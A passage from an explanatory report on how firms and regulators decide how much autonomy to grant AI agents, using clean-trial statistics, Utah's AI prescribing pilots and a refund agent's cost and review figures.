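The developer would give the certificate's issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays at or below the stated level of autonomy. The issuer would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, though renewal might be quick after a minor update.

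Such a certificate would help a buyer who can't test every agent, but it would limit how independently an agent can work without limiting how much harm it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve". These agents would get different certificates but pose similar risks.

A finance profile is better evidence about a particular bank than a certificate is, because it applies to the agent as that bank runs it rather than as the developer submitted it. For the profile's highest level of assurance, a qualified independent assessor must run the tests.

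### How many clean trials?

None of these proposals specifies how many successful cases should earn an agent more autonomy. Basic statistics can give a minimum. If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean trials, the company can be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 3%. After 500, the bound is 0.6%.

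| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate has a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 37% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 8% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.004% |

Completing 100 cases without a failure is weak evidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, because an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 37% chance of doing the same. But insisting on a perfect record can hold back a good agent, since one that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 500.

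A firm can combine this rule with the three-budget calculation. In the bug-fixing example, if each failure costs $1,000, a $20 review that catches 70% of bad changes is worthwhile only if the agent fails more than 2.9% of the time. A better version of the agent would therefore need about 105 clean trials (3 ÷ 0.029) before the firm dropped the review. The number of trials should rise in proportion to the cost of a failure, so if each failure cost $10,000, the agent would need about 1,050.

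The trials have to represent the work the agent will do, and reviewers have to catch its failures. If they catch only 70% of them, 100 cases without a known failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 4.3% instead of 3%. The company should also decide in advance what counts as a failure, or reviewers may be tempted to excuse one to keep the record clean.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. From then on, a physician checks only a regular sample, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

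If physicians find no wrong prescriptions among the first 100 patients, advance approval ends with an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. At that rate, the next 400 patients would include about 12 wrong prescriptions, and a physician would find each one only after the AI had issued it. After 500 clean cases, the bound is 0.6%, or up to 60 wrong prescriptions per 10,000 patients. That rate may be acceptable if a wrong prescription means a mild rash or a cream that doesn't work, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill someone.

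Even a perfect record would leave out several risks:

- **Rare severe harm.** Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a condition that makes a treatment dangerous. There is a 78% chance that the first 500 patients include nobody like this.
- **Uneven experience.** If the first 100 patients were spread equally over five treatments, each treatment would have only 20 cases, and its upper bound would be about 14%.
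- **A changed model.** If the company replaced the model after 400 patients, the new one would have a record of only 100 by the 500th. Its bound would be 3%, not 0.6%.
- **New kinds of case.** Early patients may differ from later ones, for example if the company starts advertising to teenagers.

An earlier Utah pilot deals better with uneven experience. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10% of later ones. If they find no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Success with one class doesn't reduce the review required for another.

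The sample is a limited safeguard because it is better at detecting a large drop in quality than a small one. If 1% of renewals are wrong, physicians who check 100 of them have a 37% chance of finding no errors.

The Nolla agreement also expires 12 months after the technology becomes available to customers, and it isn't an endorsement by the state (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). An expiry date is useful for any grant of autonomy because someone has to review the record again before extending it.

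### Objections to rules like these

Fixed levels of autonomy can become outdated quickly. ExxonMobil limits each part of its data agent to three or four steps of reasoning because models are less reliable over longer chains. That limit could soon be unnecessary, because agents are rapidly becoming able to finish longer tasks. Hsu and colleagues ask whether progress in agents will make their approach obsolete.

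The definitions may last longer than the ratings. "A person approves each payment" will mean the same thing in five years, but an agent's C3 rating may be wrong after the next model release. Frequent retesting helps, but an agent with 200 cases a month and a record that expires monthly can never get the upper bound on its error rate below 1.5%, even if it makes no mistakes. To get below that, small businesses would need to add test cases or pool their results with others that run the same setup.

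Mandatory approval can also slow work without making it safer. Anthropic warned against requiring people to approve every action for this reason in its February 2026 study of agents in use. The evidence on reliance supports this concern, since people approve many harmful requests even when they are paying attention. Feng and colleagues also list "rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents whose users mainly give approvals.

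Limiting what an agent can do is often better than adding another approval. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which an agent's changes wait as drafts or pending records before they become final. A refund agent could prepare refunds that go out after two hours unless a clerk cancels them. The agent would work alone, but most of its mistakes would be easy to undo. Safin and Balta argue that limits of this kind can justify more autonomy, though their trade-off curves are sketches that aren't based on measurements.

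The third objection is that caution causes losses that never appear in an incident log. In the example with $150 failures, reviewing every fix loses $9.50 per attempt, or $95,000 over 10,000 attempts. Bhati calls this under-delegation. In medicine, a patient might run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. The state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lists better continuity of refills, wider access and a lighter workload for clinicians as reasons for the pilot.

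Many physicians weren't persuaded. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, Utah's medical licensing board wrote a letter in April 2026 strongly recommending that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot, but the state declined. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

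A fair test would compare the AI with the care patients would otherwise get. If physicians make a serious mistake in 1% of similar renewals, an AI with a 0.5% rate would be an improvement, and demanding perfection would harm patients. If the AI's rate is known only to be below 1.2%, we can't yet tell from the record which is safer. That uncertainty is a good reason to continue the pilot and collect more cases, with physicians still reviewing them.

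### What a business should know before it decides

A manager who has to set an agent's permissions needs only a few facts, but needs them separately for each type of task. For the online shop's refund agent, they might look like this:

| | Lost parcels | Damage claims |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 490 of 500 (98%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Cost per completed task, including checking | $2.14 | $5.14 |
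| Clerk's time per completed task | 3.1 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Worst failure | Refunded one $95 order three times | Refused a valid claim for a $900 fridge |
| Model version | Supplier's September release | Supplier's September release |
| Test dates | 2–27 November 2026 | 2–27 November 2026 |

Success rates are more precise when they are based on more cases. The failure rate is probably between 1% and 4% for lost parcels, but it could be anywhere from 21% to 40% for damage claims.

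The shop can use these facts to set a different rule for each type. Checking a lost-parcel case takes three minutes and costs $1.50. If the clerk catches 70% of the agent's mistakes, the check prevents a loss in 1.4% of cases, so it pays for itself only when a mistake costs more than about $107. The agent could reasonably issue lost-parcel refunds below $100 without a check. For damage claims, a six-minute check costs $3 and prevents a loss in 21% of cases. That check pays for itself whenever a mistake costs more than about $14, so the clerk should keep checking nearly all damage claims.

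The worst failures reveal two problems that the averages don't. Three refunds of $95 would each pass a $100 limit, so the payment system should apply the limit to the total refunded on an order. The shop's approval rule covers only refunds, so a clerk would never see the refusal of the $900 claim. The shop should send refusals of expensive claims to the clerk too.

The manager should also ask where each figure came from. Hsu and colleagues label each entry in a profile as measured, checked against the agent's settings, taken from a document, or based on the owner's word, and they mark missing evidence as absent. If the supplier replaces its September model in January, the shop should bring back the checks until it has tested the new model.
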